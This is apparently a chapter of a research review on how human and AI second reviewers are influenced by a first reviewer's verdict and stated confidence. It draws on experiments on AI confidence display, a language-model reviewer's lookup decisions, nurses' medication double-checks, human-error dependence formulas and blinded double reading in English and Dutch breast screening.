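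An ideal reviewer would also do this if both confidences were calibrated and the mistakes were independent. But calibrating the AI fixes only one of the two confidences being compared. *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping* (2025) points out that designers have mostly worked on the AI's side, with confidence scores and explanations, and have often treated people's self-confidence as fixed. An overconfident person will reject good advice even when the AI's confidence score is well calibrated. This may be part of what happened in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, where people overrated their own information when they saw a confident AI.

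Seeing an AI's confidence may change how confident people are in their own judgments. In the experiment by Li and colleagues (2025), 270 people predicted from details such as age, education and occupation whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They judged 40 cases alone, then 40 with an AI that showed its verdict and confidence, then 40 alone again. The AI was right 80% of the time and its confidence averaged 80.4%, so it was close to calibrated. People alone were right 64% of the time.

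While people worked with the AI, their average confidence in their own judgements moved about 0.4 of a standard deviation towards the AI's average. Most of the shift remained after the AI was removed. It was weaker for people who learned after each case whether they had been right, and they showed no clear difference between the first 40 cases and the last 40. The size of the shift did not differ detectably between people who had the final say, people whose system adopted the more confident of the two answers, and people who only watched the AI decide.

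Throughout the experiment, people stated their confidence in each case before they saw the AI's answer to it, so the shift must have come from earlier cases. Making reviewers judge first therefore prevents the AI's answer to a case from influencing their judgement of that case, but earlier cases may still affect how confident they are in general.

Moving closer to the AI's confidence made most participants more overconfident. While working with the AI, 201 of the 270 were more confident than their accuracy justified but less confident than the AI. Before the AI was introduced, more accurate participants were slightly more confident (a correlation of 0.17), but this correlation disappeared afterwards. When participants made the final decision, those whose confidence matched their accuracy less well rejected more of the AI's correct advice, though this is only a correlation.

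The experiment's design has a gap because everyone saw an AI with the same average confidence, and no group saw the AI's verdicts without its confidence. The researchers argue that the AI did not just make people more confident, because some who started out more confident than the AI became less so. A firmer test would show one group an AI with an average confidence of 60% and another an AI with an average of 80%, then check whether the second group ends up more confident than the first.

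Relying on advice may also raise people's confidence even when the screen shows no confidence figure. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), people who relied more on a chatbot's advice were afterwards more confident in the AI and in themselves. They wrote more detailed answers, probably because the advice was wordy, but they failed to check it thoroughly and missed key information. The study measured people's confidence in the AI, not confidence stated by the AI.

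### When the AI's confidence is wrong

Unlike the person in the worked example, real people don't trust a bad confidence label completely, so we need experiments to measure how much such a label reduces their accuracy.

Designers can usually hide a poor confidence, so the most useful comparison for them is between showing it and hiding it. Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2023), in *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, made this comparison with 135 people and the same kind of blurred pictures as before. People classified each picture alone, then saw the AI's advice and could change their answer. About half saw only the AI's top answer, and the rest also saw its confidence. Each person worked with one of three AIs: one worse than people at the task, one about as good, and one better.

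Showing the confidence raised the odds of a correct final answer by 14% with the best AI, lowered them by 23% with the worst, and had no clear effect with the middle one. The 23% drop means that a person who would have been right 80% of the time when shown only the verdict would be right about 75% of the time when also shown the confidence.

The confidence display also made people more willing to switch to the worst AI's answers and less willing to switch to the best AI's. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suspect that the worst AI's confidence misled people, since it was the most poorly calibrated of the three, but they acknowledge that they cannot separate poor calibration from poor accuracy. People who saw the confidence also saw the AI's second and third choices, which may have led them away from a correct first answer.

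Seeing an AI's confidence can modestly improve people's accuracy even when the AI is often unsure. Vasudevanallur Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues (2023), in *Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge*, asked 201 people to name plants and animals in photographs. Everyone answered first and then saw the AI's suggestions in order of likelihood. Those who also saw the probabilities were then right 57% of the time, compared with 52% for those who saw only the order. Both groups had been right roughly 36% of the time before seeing the suggestions, and neither beat the AI's first suggestion, which was right for 59% of the pictures.

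#### Too sure and not sure enough

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, kept the AI's accuracy the same and changed only its confidence. In their first experiment, 126 people decided whether photographs came from New York, Chicago or San Francisco. They judged each photograph, saw the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage, then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time in all three groups, but its confidence averaged 60% in one, 70% in another and 80% in the third.

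After ten practice photographs, participants had to say whether the AI's confidence was too low, about right or too high. Only 29% of those with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident AI answered correctly. Most thought the confidence was about right. That isn't surprising, because they weren't told the right answers for the photographs and could only compare the AI with their own guesses.

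They then judged 30 more photographs. In a second experiment, another 126 people did the same, but they were told whether their AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, and were shown the right answers during practice. The table shows how often people adopted the AI's advice and how many percentage points of accuracy they gained over their first answers.

| AI's average confidence (accuracy 70%) | Adopted advice, no help | Gain, no help | Adopted advice, with help | Gain, with help |
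|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 6.5 | 45% | 7.0 |
| 70% | 57% | 11.9 | 59% | 12.5 |
| 80% | 70% | 7.2 | 46% | 8.0 |

A ten-point error in the AI's confidence, in either direction, reduced people's benefit by about five points. People followed too much wrong advice from the overconfident AI and rejected too much correct advice from the underconfident one. Every group still gained something. People without any AI scored 65.1% on these photographs, so if the groups started near that level, those with a badly calibrated AI ended at about 72%, slightly above the AI's own score. No group saw the AI's verdict without a confidence, so the experiment can't show whether people with a miscalibrated AI would have done better without seeing one.

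Telling people how the AI was calibrated did little to improve their accuracy. About three-quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now described its confidence correctly, but a quarter still got it wrong even though they had been told the answer. People with the overconfident AI became much more sceptical and adopted its advice less often than people with the well-calibrated AI did, so they avoided some wrong answers but also rejected right ones. People with the underconfident AI should have started to trust it more, but there was no clear sign that they did.

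This is probably because people took the statement about the AI's confidence as a criticism of the AI. They rated its predictions as less trustworthy than people who weren't shown the statement did, although the AI was equally accurate for both groups. The statement also gave the direction of the error but not its size. "Subtract ten points" would have been easier to act on, but the researchers didn't test that.

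#### A misleading label on a single case

Fregosi and colleagues tested what happens when the stated confidence is misleading on particular cases. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. People answered first, then saw advice that the researchers had scripted to look like an AI's, with its confidence described as high, medium or low. The advice was right on ten puzzles and wrong on ten. In a pilot, people answering alone were right only about 26% of the time.

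The study calls the AI's confidence "calibrated" on the eight puzzles where right advice came with high confidence or wrong advice with low confidence, and "miscalibrated" on the seven where the reverse was true. The remaining five had medium confidence. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the calibrated puzzles but by only 2 on the miscalibrated ones.

The 20 and the 2 show how people did when the label happened to point the right way and when it didn't. They don't measure the benefit of calibrating an AI, because even a perfectly calibrated AI is wrong on one in twenty of the verdicts it gives with 95% confidence, and each of those would be miscalibrated under this study's definition. All participants also saw the same puzzles in the same order, so some of the difference may come from the puzzles themselves.

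Participants took high confidence as a reason to accept the advice and low confidence as a reason to reject it. But of the 15 puzzles with high or low confidence, the label correctly indicated whether to accept the advice on only eight, which is barely better than chance. A reviewer who knew this would have mostly ignored the label, but the participants did not know it.

Fregosi and colleagues found more harm from too little AI confidence than from too much. Their index is above 1 when the harmful response is more common than the helpful one. When people started with the right answer and then saw wrong advice, the index was 0.14 at low confidence and 0.46 at high confidence, so most kept their correct answer even when the AI was confident. When people started with a wrong answer and then saw the right one, the index was 0.53 at high confidence but 5.96 at low confidence, so most kept their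 mistake when the AI sounded unsure.

This fits people who judge first and discount advice. They need a strong reason to change their answer, and an adviser's low confidence gives them an excuse to keep it. A person who sees the AI's verdict from the start has no answer of their own to defend, so a confident mistake might do more harm in that case.

### Learning what a confidence is worth

People might correct for wrong confidence if they saw often enough whether the AI was right. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested this with 200 people over 50 rounds each. In each round, people watched coloured dots for one second, saw an AI's answer for the most common colour and its confidence in that answer, and judged whether the AI was right. They were then told immediately if the answer was right. Each colour had the same number of dots, so the AI's confidence was the only clue.

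The AI was right half the time in all four groups, but its confidence was distributed differently.

| AI's confidence | Correct in the first 10 rounds | Correct in the last 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed, so that low confidence meant a right answer | 42% | 69% |

By the end, people with the overconfident or underconfident AI did as well as people with the standard one. Reversed confidence was much harder to learn, and 44% of people in that group failed to learn the pattern, compared with less than 15% in each of the others. They ended up ignoring the confidence, which is safer than trusting it but wastes the information it carried.

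Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a formula for how people translate the AI's stated confidence into the accuracy they expect:

log-odds of expected accuracy = b + w × log-odds of stated confidence

Here b is general trust in the AI and w is how strongly people respond to differences in its confidence. If b is 0 and w is 1, people treat the AI's stated confidence as its accuracy. Before any feedback, b averaged 0.60 and w averaged 0.69. With those values, a person reads 50% confidence as 65% accuracy, 80% as 83% and 20% as 41%. New users in this experiment therefore took high confidence roughly as stated, but assumed that the AI was more accurate than it stated when it was unsure.

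After each round, both numbers shift in proportion to the surprise. Suppose someone with an overconfident AI expects 83% accuracy and the AI turns out to be wrong. The surprise is 0.83, and people in that group had an estimated learning rate of 0.46 for b after a mistake, so b falls by about 0.38. After this one confident error, they expect the AI to be right about 55% of the time when it reports 50% confidence, down from 65%.

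This looks much more hopeful than the experiment with city photographs, where help made little difference. But people in that experiment had only ten rounds with feedback and had to weigh the AI's opinions against their own, while people in the dots experiment had only what the AI told them. The confidence in the dots experiment was also unusually informative. In the standard group, an AI that stated 70% was nearly always right, and an ideal observer could have judged 97% of its answers correctly. Fact-checkers cannot expect an AI's confidence to separate its right answers from its wrong ones so cleanly.

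Feedback was not enough in the 2023 experiment with blurred pictures either. People saw the right answer after each of 192 pictures, but they were still less accurate when they saw the worst AI's confidence than when they saw only its verdict. They may have learned to correct for the confidence somewhat, but too slowly or too little for it to help.

In ordinary review work, reviewers often get no feedback. A fact-checker who wrongly accepts a verdict of "false, 95% confident" usually isn't told of the mistake. Li and Steyvers expect learning to be harder when the truth comes late or never. Their experiment had only one short session, so we also don't know how long the correction lasts or whether it persists after the AI is updated.

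### When the second reviewer is a language model

When the second reviewer is a language model, researchers can control what it remembers of its own first answer. Kumaran and colleagues asked models questions with two possible answers, such as which of two latitudes belongs to a city (*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind in Large Language Models*, 2025). They then gave the model advice attributed to another model, along with that model's stated accuracy, and asked for a final answer. The stated accuracy was an average over many questions, so the model did not learn how confident its adviser was about the particular question.

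The ideal revision can be calculated from the odds. If a model is 70% sure of its answer and an independent adviser that is right 70% of the time disagrees, the two cancel out and the model's confidence should fall to 50%. If the adviser agrees, the model's confidence should rise to 84%.

Kumaran and colleagues found two departures from this. When a model could see its own first answer, it became more confident in that answer and changed it less often than when the answer was hidden, much as people discount advice after committing themselves. But the models also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them compared with advice that agreed, so disagreement could sway them more than it should. Newer systems have overtaken the models tested (Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview), and the balance between these two effects may well be different in them.

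For an AI second reviewer, then, the order of events matters less than what is in the model's context when it decides. A designer can have the model judge a case alone, record its verdict, and then show it the first reviewer's verdict but not its own. This isn't possible with a human reviewer, who would remember the verdict they had just given.

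## Why second reviewers search less after seeing a verdict

Most of the experiments on weighing advice gave people all the evidence, such as a blurred picture, a logic puzzle or a field of dots. Someone who reviews the claim about the town bridge has to find the evidence. They decide how many pages to open and when to stop, and seeing a verdict can change those decisions. The theorem that information cannot hurt an ideal reviewer doesn't cover this case. A reviewer who stops early can miss the first reviewer's mistake, even if the verdict didn't persuade them of anything, because they never opened the page that would have shown it.

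### What a search is worth

Searching takes time, and it pays off only if there is a mistake to find. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, turns this into a formula. Suppose a reviewer believes that a verdict is wrong with probability q. If it is wrong, the chance of finding the mistake within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find one. A mistake costs R minutes to repair if the reviewer finds it and c minutes if it gets through. The search time with the lowest expected total cost is then

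V = κ × ln(q × (c − R) / κ)

or zero if the formula gives a negative number.

Lijo's example sets κ at 5 minutes, R at 10 and c at 600. With those values, a fact-checker who sees "false, 60% confident" and believes the figure should search for about 19 minutes, and one who sees "false, 95% confident" should search for about 9. The catch rate falls from 98% to 83%. The shorter search is still the best policy if the confidence is calibrated. The more confident verdicts contain fewer mistakes, so about 0.85% of claims have an uncaught mistake at either level.

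Suppose the AI is wrong on 20% of the verdicts it labels 95% confident. The fact-checker still stops after 9 minutes, when 16 minutes would have been right, and uncaught mistakes rise from 0.85% of claims to 3.4%. On average, stopping early saves 7 minutes of searching per claim but adds 15 minutes of trouble later, and the reviewer's records will show only the time saved.

A verdict without a stated confidence also lowers q if it comes from a colleague or a machine that is nearly always right.

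Shared responsibility lowers c, the cost a reviewer assigns to a missed mistake. Lijo's reviewer counts the whole cost, but a reviewer who shares the blame with whoever gave the first verdict may count only half. On a verdict with 95% confidence, halving c reduces the reviewer's best search time from 9 minutes to about 5, and the catch rate from 83% to 66%. Conte and Jacobs (1997), in *Redundant systems influences on performance*, contrast this view with the traditional engineering view that safety rises linearly with the number of backups. A human backup's motivation depends on how reliable they think the rest of the system is.

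### An AI reviewer that calculates whether to look

People spend less time on an AI's confident assessments, but it is hard to know what error rate they assume. Lijo avoided this problem by testing a language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, and giving it the error rate.

The model reviewed drafts of short financial briefs, each with nine figures about three companies. Each draft contained either no mistake or one planted error, such as a figure from the wrong quarter. The model could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, and nine lookups covered the whole draft. It was told to count each lookup as 3 minutes and each uncaught error as 10 hours, so a full 27-minute check was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error. The model saw the draft and the drafter's general error rate, but no confidence levels for individual figures.

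When Lijo told the model the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose. The formula predicts a gradual increase, but in 96% of reviews the model made either no lookups or all nine. At an error rate of 2%, it checked nothing in three out of four reviews. At 10% and above, it always checked everything.

Lijo then gave the model 40 drafts from a batch in which 30% had an error, but told it that 3% did. The model made 7.2 fewer lookups on average than when it was told the correct rate for the same drafts, and it made none in 29 of the 40 reviews. A wrong figure remained in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when the stated rate was correct.

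The false rate led the model to miss errors only because it reduced the search. Whenever the model looked up a line that exposed the planted error, it corrected the figure. Warning the model to treat the drafter's record as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, it labeled the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing. Lijo cites work by Alexopoulos and colleagues on AI code review in which removing misleading background information, rather than warning about it, restored the reviewer's ability to detect flaws.

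This small study by a single researcher tested one model, which followed a price list in its instructions. A person would probably not calculate so literally. But the experiment isolates the mechanism more cleanly than studies of people can, because the software logged every lookup. In the 20 drafts where the model was told nothing about the author, it checked every line.

### People who share a check

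People also tend to search less once others have given an opinion. Sulik, Efferson and McKay (abstract in Lewis, 2021, *Bias Training*) report that social information makes people more likely to jump to conclusions from too little data. Social loafing is a separate effect, in which people put less effort into a task in a team than they would alone.

Cymek and Manzey (2022) had pairs of people check the quality of chemical products one after the other. The second person could see how well the first was doing. When the first made almost no mistakes, the second checked less and less often, and therefore missed more of the remaining defects than people who worked alone. This account comes from *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), which reports a follow-up at the same Berlin university with a robot as the first reviewer.

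In the follow-up, 42 students searched 320 pictures of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. The pictures were blurred except in a small window that the students moved with the mouse, so the software could record where they looked and for how long. Half worked alone. The others received boards on which a robot arm had supposedly already marked the defects, with no confidence shown. The robot's marks were perfect for the first three-quarters of the session, and then it missed five defects.

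Students who worked alone found an average of 4.2 of those five defects, compared with 3.3 for students who worked after the robot. The difference is barely statistically significant and, based on the reported test statistic, appears to be so only with a one-sided test.

The two groups did not differ detectably in effort. Both uncovered roughly 90% of each board and took about the same time, although the statistical comparison covers only the period before the robot's misses. *Lean back or lean in?* suggests that the students who searched after the robot looked without seeing. It cites an earlier experiment by Manzey and colleagues in which people opened the information that showed an automated aid was wrong, failed to notice the error, and afterwards did not know what it contained. A reviewer who paid little attention may therefore still appear thorough in a log of pages opened or minutes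 spent.

Loafing is one explanation, and the rarity of the remaining defects is another. Students working alone had 96 defects to find, while those working after the robot had only five unmarked ones, all near the end. People often miss rare things even when they are trying to find them. A good first reviewer leaves few mistakes uncaught, so even a motivated second reviewer faces this difficulty.

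Sharing a task can reduce effort even in experiments that don't test the effect of seeing a partner's verdict. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), Cymek had people monitor an automated process while doing other work, either alone or with a partner. Partners who expected only the team's result to count each made fewer cross-checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Their combined total was no better than one person's. Partners who expected feedback on their own performance worked about as hard as people working alone, and together they did better than one person.

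In 2000, Skitka and colleagues had similarly found that two-person crews in a simulated cockpit were as likely as individuals to miss events that their automated aid failed to announce, and to follow its wrong instructions. But loafing doesn't appear in every shared task. Onnasch and Panayotidis (2020) had people fill gift bags with cotton balls, either alone or alongside a human or robot partner, and found no difference in speed or mistakes.

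Seeing an earlier reviewer's work can also direct a search without shortening it. Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020), in *Primers or Reminders?*, asked 85 software developers to review a code change. Some could see an earlier reviewer's comment pointing out a bug. If the bug was of a kind reviewers don't normally look for, the comment made them more likely to find another like it. They were no less likely to find other kinds of bugs.

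The results probably differ from those with the circuit boards because the earlier reviewers communicated different things. A comment about one bug doesn't show whether the rest of the code is sound, and may even suggest that the author was careless. A robot that has marked every defect for an hour gives people good reason to think that an unmarked board is clean. The developers saw a finding with no stated confidence, so the experiment doesn't show what effect "no bugs, 95% confident" would have.

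### When a second nurse checks the medicine

Hospitals have run second reviews on a large scale for decades. Many require a second nurse to check a medicine before the first nurse gives it to a patient. In an independent double-check, neither nurse tells the other what to expect. In a primed double-check, the first nurse passes on a detail, such as "this is 5 ml of paracetamol", and the second confirms it. Priming reveals all or part of the first nurse's verdict, but not how confident the first nurse is in it.

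Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, review 14 studies of how well nurses follow these rules. In one study, trained observers at a children's hospital in Sydney watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. The hospital's policy required an independent check for most medicines and explained step by step how to do one. Of the 3,563 doses that needed a check, 36 (1.0%) got an independent check, 92.5% got a primed check, and 6.5% got an incomplete check or none.

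A reviewer who did not know which doses had been double-checked compared what the observers saw with the patients' charts. The odds ratios below compare the odds of an error with and without a double-check, adjusted for 13 characteristics of the patients, nurses and setting. A ratio below 1 means fewer errors with the check.

| Hospital policy | Doses double-checked | Errors per 100 doses, checked | Errors per 100 doses, not checked | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
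|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check required | 93.5% | 72 | 71 | 0.89 (0.65 to 1.21) |
| Check optional | 26% | 29 | 37 | 0.71 (0.54 to 0.95) |

Required checks had no measurable benefit, although the interval does not rule out a moderate one. The checks took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes each and cost the hospital an estimated 2.7 million Australian dollars a year.

Optional checks were associated with fewer errors, even though only seven of the 416 were independent, so priming doesn't seem to make a check worthless. Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask for an optional check, which suggests that many of these requests came from doubt. A colleague who says "I'm not sure about this dose" gives the second nurse a reason to look that a routine request doesn't. But nurses who asked for a check were also less likely to be multitasking, so their doses might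 have had fewer errors even without the check.

The same problem affects the required checks. Nurses skipped or shortened only 231 of them, possibly when the dose was simple or the ward was chaotic. The nurses also knew someone was watching. Most importantly, the study had too few independent checks to show whether priming was why required checks failed to help. Other possible reasons are that each nurse left the responsibility to the other, that the check had become a ritual, or that junior nurses deferred to senior ones.

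The wider literature doesn't settle the matter. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), a systematic review of 13 studies, rated only three as good quality. One of these linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and one measured only how often nurses did the checks. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, agreed that good studies were scarce but still recommended independent checks for selected cases. A randomised simulation, Douglass, Elder and Watson's *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (2018), supports that recommendation, since double-checking caught more planted errors than single checking. But many errors still went undetected, and in some pairs the second nurse wrongly reassured a first nurse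 who had voiced concerns.

A larger simulation in 2026 tested independent checks with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals and 640 chances to catch a planted error. Single checks caught 66.3% of the errors and independent double-checks caught 77.7%. The whole benefit came from nurses with at least five years' experience, who caught 63.2% with single checks and 82.5% with double-checks. Less experienced nurses caught 73.0% with single checks and 67.0% with double-checks, a difference that could be due to chance. They also caught 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers. A first checker has no earlier verdict to see, so this loss must have another cause, most likely knowing that a colleague would check too. No hospital trial has yet compared independent checks with primed ones.

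The studies in Zhao and colleagues' review suggest that nurses, too, search more when they expect it to be useful. They were more likely to double-check when they thought the drug was dangerous, the calculation was hard or the patient was fragile, and when they had less confidence in a colleague's checking. Interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a free colleague made checks less likely. Nurses who did check did not always do so independently. In a British children's hospital, they completed 11 of the 15 steps in a check at least 90% of the time but calculated the dose independently less than a third of the time.

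Reminders, training with feedback and barcode systems increased the number of checks in some hospitals, but the evaluations were few and inconsistent. A second nurse's signature also does not show that the nurse checked independently. The workplace can make checking difficult too. Sutherland, Phipps and colleagues (2024) found in *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* that formal checks did not fit into the work of three English children's wards. In one ward, a computer trolley took up so much of the medicine room that two nurses could hardly work there together.

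### Putting a number on dependence

High-hazard industries also rely on two-person checks, and in *Check Mate*, Watson and Sides note that confidence in these checks persists despite a lack of evidence. Engineers who estimate accident risk still need a figure for how much a second check helps. Many take it from Swain and Guttmann's 1983 handbook for the US nuclear regulator, which sets out the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP).

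An assessor first estimates N, the share of errors the second reviewer would miss when working independently. The assessor then judges how strongly the second reviewer depends on the first and picks one of five formulas. The last two columns below assume that N is 10% and that the first reviewer errs in 5% of cases. They exclude false overturns.

| Dependence | Share of errors the second reviewer misses | If N is 10% | Cases still wrong after both reviews |
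|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 10% | 0.5% |
| Low | (1 + 19N) / 20 | 14.5% | 0.73% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) / 7 | 22.9% | 1.14% |
| High | (1 + N) / 2 | 55% | 2.75% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 5% |

Out of 10,000 cases, the first reviewer gets 500 wrong. An independent second reviewer leaves 50 of these errors uncorrected, and a highly dependent one leaves 275.

All the formulas assume that the second reviewer repeats the first reviewer's error in some share of cases and works independently in the rest. That share is one in 20 for low dependence, one in seven for moderate and one in two for high. When dependence is high, hiring a better second reviewer does little to fix a weak second review. Cutting N, the second reviewer's miss rate when working independently, from 10% to 1% lowers the overall miss rate only from 55% to 50.5%.

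The shares are conventions that experts agreed on, not measurements, and the choice of level for a particular check is also a convention. As a rough comparison, students in the circuit-board study missed 15% of the five defects when working alone and 34% when inspecting after the robot. For an N of 15%, the moderate formula gives about 27% and the high one about 58%.

In the 2026 simulation, nurses checking alone missed 33.7% of errors, and pairs missed 22.3%. Pairs would have missed about 11% if their checks were fully independent, and 22.5% according to the high-dependence formula. The close match to the formula may be a coincidence, since the figures average over easy and hard errors and over nurses of very different ability. But the nurses in each pair were supposed to tell each other nothing, so something other than a shared verdict must have made them miss more than independent checkers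 would. Possible causes include errors that both nurses found hard to spot and reduced effort by the less experienced first checkers. Hiding the first verdict would not remove either of these.

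## Second reviewers who see a human colleague's verdict

Breast-screening programmes can compare second readers who see the first reader's verdict with those who don't, a comparison that hospitals lack for medicine checks. The programmes have records of more than a million women and later learned which of them had cancer, so researchers can test whether second readers follow a verdict they can see and whether doing so affects their accuracy.

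### A million English mammograms

Cooper and colleagues analysed the records of 1,119,191 women at 43 English centres, using data from a trial about how readers' performance changes as they work through a batch. The screening software logged whether the first reader's verdict was hidden when the second reader saved an opinion. It was hidden for 34.2% of the women. For the rest, the second reader could see whether the first reader wanted to recall the woman, but saw no stated confidence.

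Second readers were more likely to recall a woman if they could see that a colleague had recalled her. When the first reader recalled a woman, informed second readers also recalled her in 74.7% of cases and blinded ones in 69.8%. These are estimates for a woman of average age at her first screen, from a model that allows for differences between readers and centres. There was no difference when the first reader judged the screen normal. Informed second readers recalled 2.32% of these women and blinded ones 2.33%.

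The influence may have run in only one direction because first readers pass about 95% of women. A second reader already expects "normal", so seeing it would change little, whereas a recall is unusual enough to prompt another look. Whatever the reason, seeing "normal" did not make second readers less willing to overrule it, which is reassuring for anyone who relies on them to find missed cancers.

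The next table shows the verdicts through to the final decision. All disagreements went to arbitration. The row for recalls by both readers comes from combining the published rates.

| Per 10,000 women | Second reader blinded | Second reader informed |
|---|---|---|
| First reader recalls | 509 | 535 |
| Both readers recall | 312 | 358 |
| Readers disagree | 357 | 337 |
| Recalled after arbitration | 396 | 416 |
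| Cancers found | 88 | 86 |

The final recall rate was therefore 3.96% with blinding and 4.16% without it, and the programme found cancer in 0.88% of women with blinding and 0.86% without. The positive predictive value, the share of recalled women who have cancer, was 22.1% with blinding and 20.6% without. If blinding caused these differences, it spared 20 women in every 10,000 an unnecessary recall without reducing the number of cancers found.

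The small difference in cancers found could easily be due to chance. Cooper and colleagues also counted interval cancers, which are those diagnosed within three years after a clear screen. Of the screen-detected and interval cancers combined, screening found 82.4% with blinding and 82.6% without, so there is no sign that blinding improved sensitivity.

The top row of the table makes it hard to attribute the lower recall rate to blinding. First readers have no earlier verdict to copy, but they too recalled about 5% fewer women when the second reader was blinded. The final number of recalls was also about 5% lower, so the difference between the first readers could account for the whole result. Centres that used blinding may have had more experienced readers, or served women whose mammograms were easier to read.

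Copying could also explain it. In the raw counts, informed second readers agreed with 67.0% of first-reader recalls and blinded ones with 61.4%. With 535 first-reader recalls per 10,000 women, blinding the second reader would have sent 30 more women's cases to arbitration. Arbitrators seem to have recalled about a fifth of disputed cases, so they would have cleared roughly 24 of these 30 women. The actual difference in final recalls was 20.

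Cooper and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by looking only at the six centres that used both kinds of reading, which had screened 179,573 women. The odds of recall there were 12% lower with blinding, similar to the result in the full data. This makes differences between centres a less likely explanation, but it doesn't rule out differences between readers, because readers who choose to hide their verdict may also be more careful about recalls.

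Part of the gap between first readers could be an effect of blinding. Cooper and colleagues suggest that people may judge differently when they know a colleague will see their verdict. A first reader in that position might recall a doubtful case to be safe. If so, adjusting for the first readers' behaviour would remove some of blinding's real benefit.

The evidence that second readers follow a visible recall decision is therefore much stronger than the evidence that hiding it improves the programme. Cooper and colleagues still recommend blinding for centres that arbitrate disagreements.

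### What arbitration does to the benefit of blinding

From 2009 to 2011, a Dutch screening programme made a better-controlled comparison of blinded and informed second reading. Its radiologists switched between the two every month, so both groups came from the same programme. They read 44,491 screens blinded and 42,996 informed. Informed readers saw the first reader's decision, but again no stated confidence.

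According to Cooper and colleagues, blinding raised the programme's sensitivity from 76% to 83% and reduced interval cancers from 2.1 to 1.5 per 1,000 women. But healthy women also had more tests. In *Comparison of the diagnostic workup of women referred*, Weber, Klompenhouwer and colleagues (2015) report that benign needle biopsies guided by ultrasound rose from 1.4 to 2.6 per 1,000 screens, and those guided by X-ray from 4.7 to 5.9.

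In England, blinding was associated with fewer recalls and no change in sensitivity, whereas in the Netherlands it increased both. This is probably mainly because the Dutch programme had no arbitration. A woman was sent for more tests if either radiologist wanted to recall her, so the second reader could add a recall but never cancel one. When a blinded second reader disagreed with a verdict of "normal", another woman was recalled, and some of those women had cancer. In England, the same disagreement only sent her mammograms to an arbitrator.

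The Dutch figures also suggest that second readers there followed "normal" verdicts. They could only add recalls, so the lower recall rate in informed months means they added fewer, unless the first readers had changed their own behaviour. English second readers showed no such reluctance to overrule "normal" verdicts. The difference might arise because a Dutch radiologist who overruled "normal" took sole responsibility for sending a woman to hospital, but neither study tested that explanation.

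To estimate the effect of arbitration, the Dutch researchers later asked third radiologists to settle the disagreements from both kinds of month. They tried this for all disagreements and for a subset chosen by how suspicious the finding looked. Dutch readers grade findings on the BI-RADS scale, on which a recall can be a 0, meaning low suspicion, or a 4 or 5, meaning higher suspicion. In *Arbitration of discrepant BI-RADS 0 recalls by a third reader*, Klompenhouwer, Weber and colleagues sent only the disputed low-suspicion recalls to the third radiologist.

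The first figure in each cell below is for blinded reading and the second for informed reading.

| What happens to a disagreement | Recalls per 1,000 women | Cancers found per 1,000 women | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The woman is always recalled | 34 / 28 | 7.5 / 6.6 | 83% / 76% |
| A third radiologist settles low-suspicion cases | 28 / 25 | 7.3 / 6.5 | 81% / 75% |
| A third radiologist settles every case | 22 / 23 | 6.8 / 6.3 | 76% / 73% |

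With no arbitration, blinded reading finds 0.9 more cancers per 1,000 women than informed reading but leads to six more recalls. With full arbitration, it finds 0.5 more cancers and leads to one fewer recall. The extra recalls disappear because the third radiologist decides against recall in most of the extra disagreements that blinding produces. Cooper and colleagues point out that nobody tested the differences in the bottom row for statistical significance, so the difference of 0.5 cancers may be due to chance.

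Arbitration also dismisses some real cancers. In the blinded months, it would have lowered the number found from 7.5 to 6.8 per 1,000, undoing most of the gain from blinding. However, the third radiologists were judging old cases, with no patient waiting for the answer, and might have been more cautious in a live programme.

The programme could therefore use blinding either to find more cancers or to avoid recalls. Per 1,000 women, blinded reading with full arbitration finds about as many cancers as informed reading without arbitration (6.8 against 6.6) and recalls 22 women instead of 28. Someone who considers a missed cancer much worse than an unnecessary test would choose blinded reading without arbitration for its higher sensitivity.

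Unlike second readers in either programme, a fact-checker with the final say on an AI's verdicts can remove flags as well as add them. Hiding the AI's verdict from the fact-checker would produce more disagreements here too, but the gain would depend on how often the fact-checker is right when they disagree.

### What blinded second readers find

For that, we need to know how many of a second reader's disagreements are useful. Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, followed 99,013 screens that two radiologists in the same part of the Netherlands had each read without seeing the other's verdict. The programme still recalled every woman they disagreed about.

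First readers recalled 2,928 women, of whom 616 (21%) had cancer. Second readers recalled another 612, of whom 82 (13%) had cancer. We would expect a lower rate among the extra recalls because the first readers had already recalled the obvious cases, and about three-quarters of the extra recalls were in the low-suspicion category.

Counting the interval cancers of the next two years, the first readers missed 250 cancers, and the blinded second readers caught 82 of them, or roughly 33%. The true catch rate for visible cancers was probably higher, since some interval cancers could not have been seen on the earlier mammogram. The study had no informed group, so it can't show how much of the catch rate is due to blinding.

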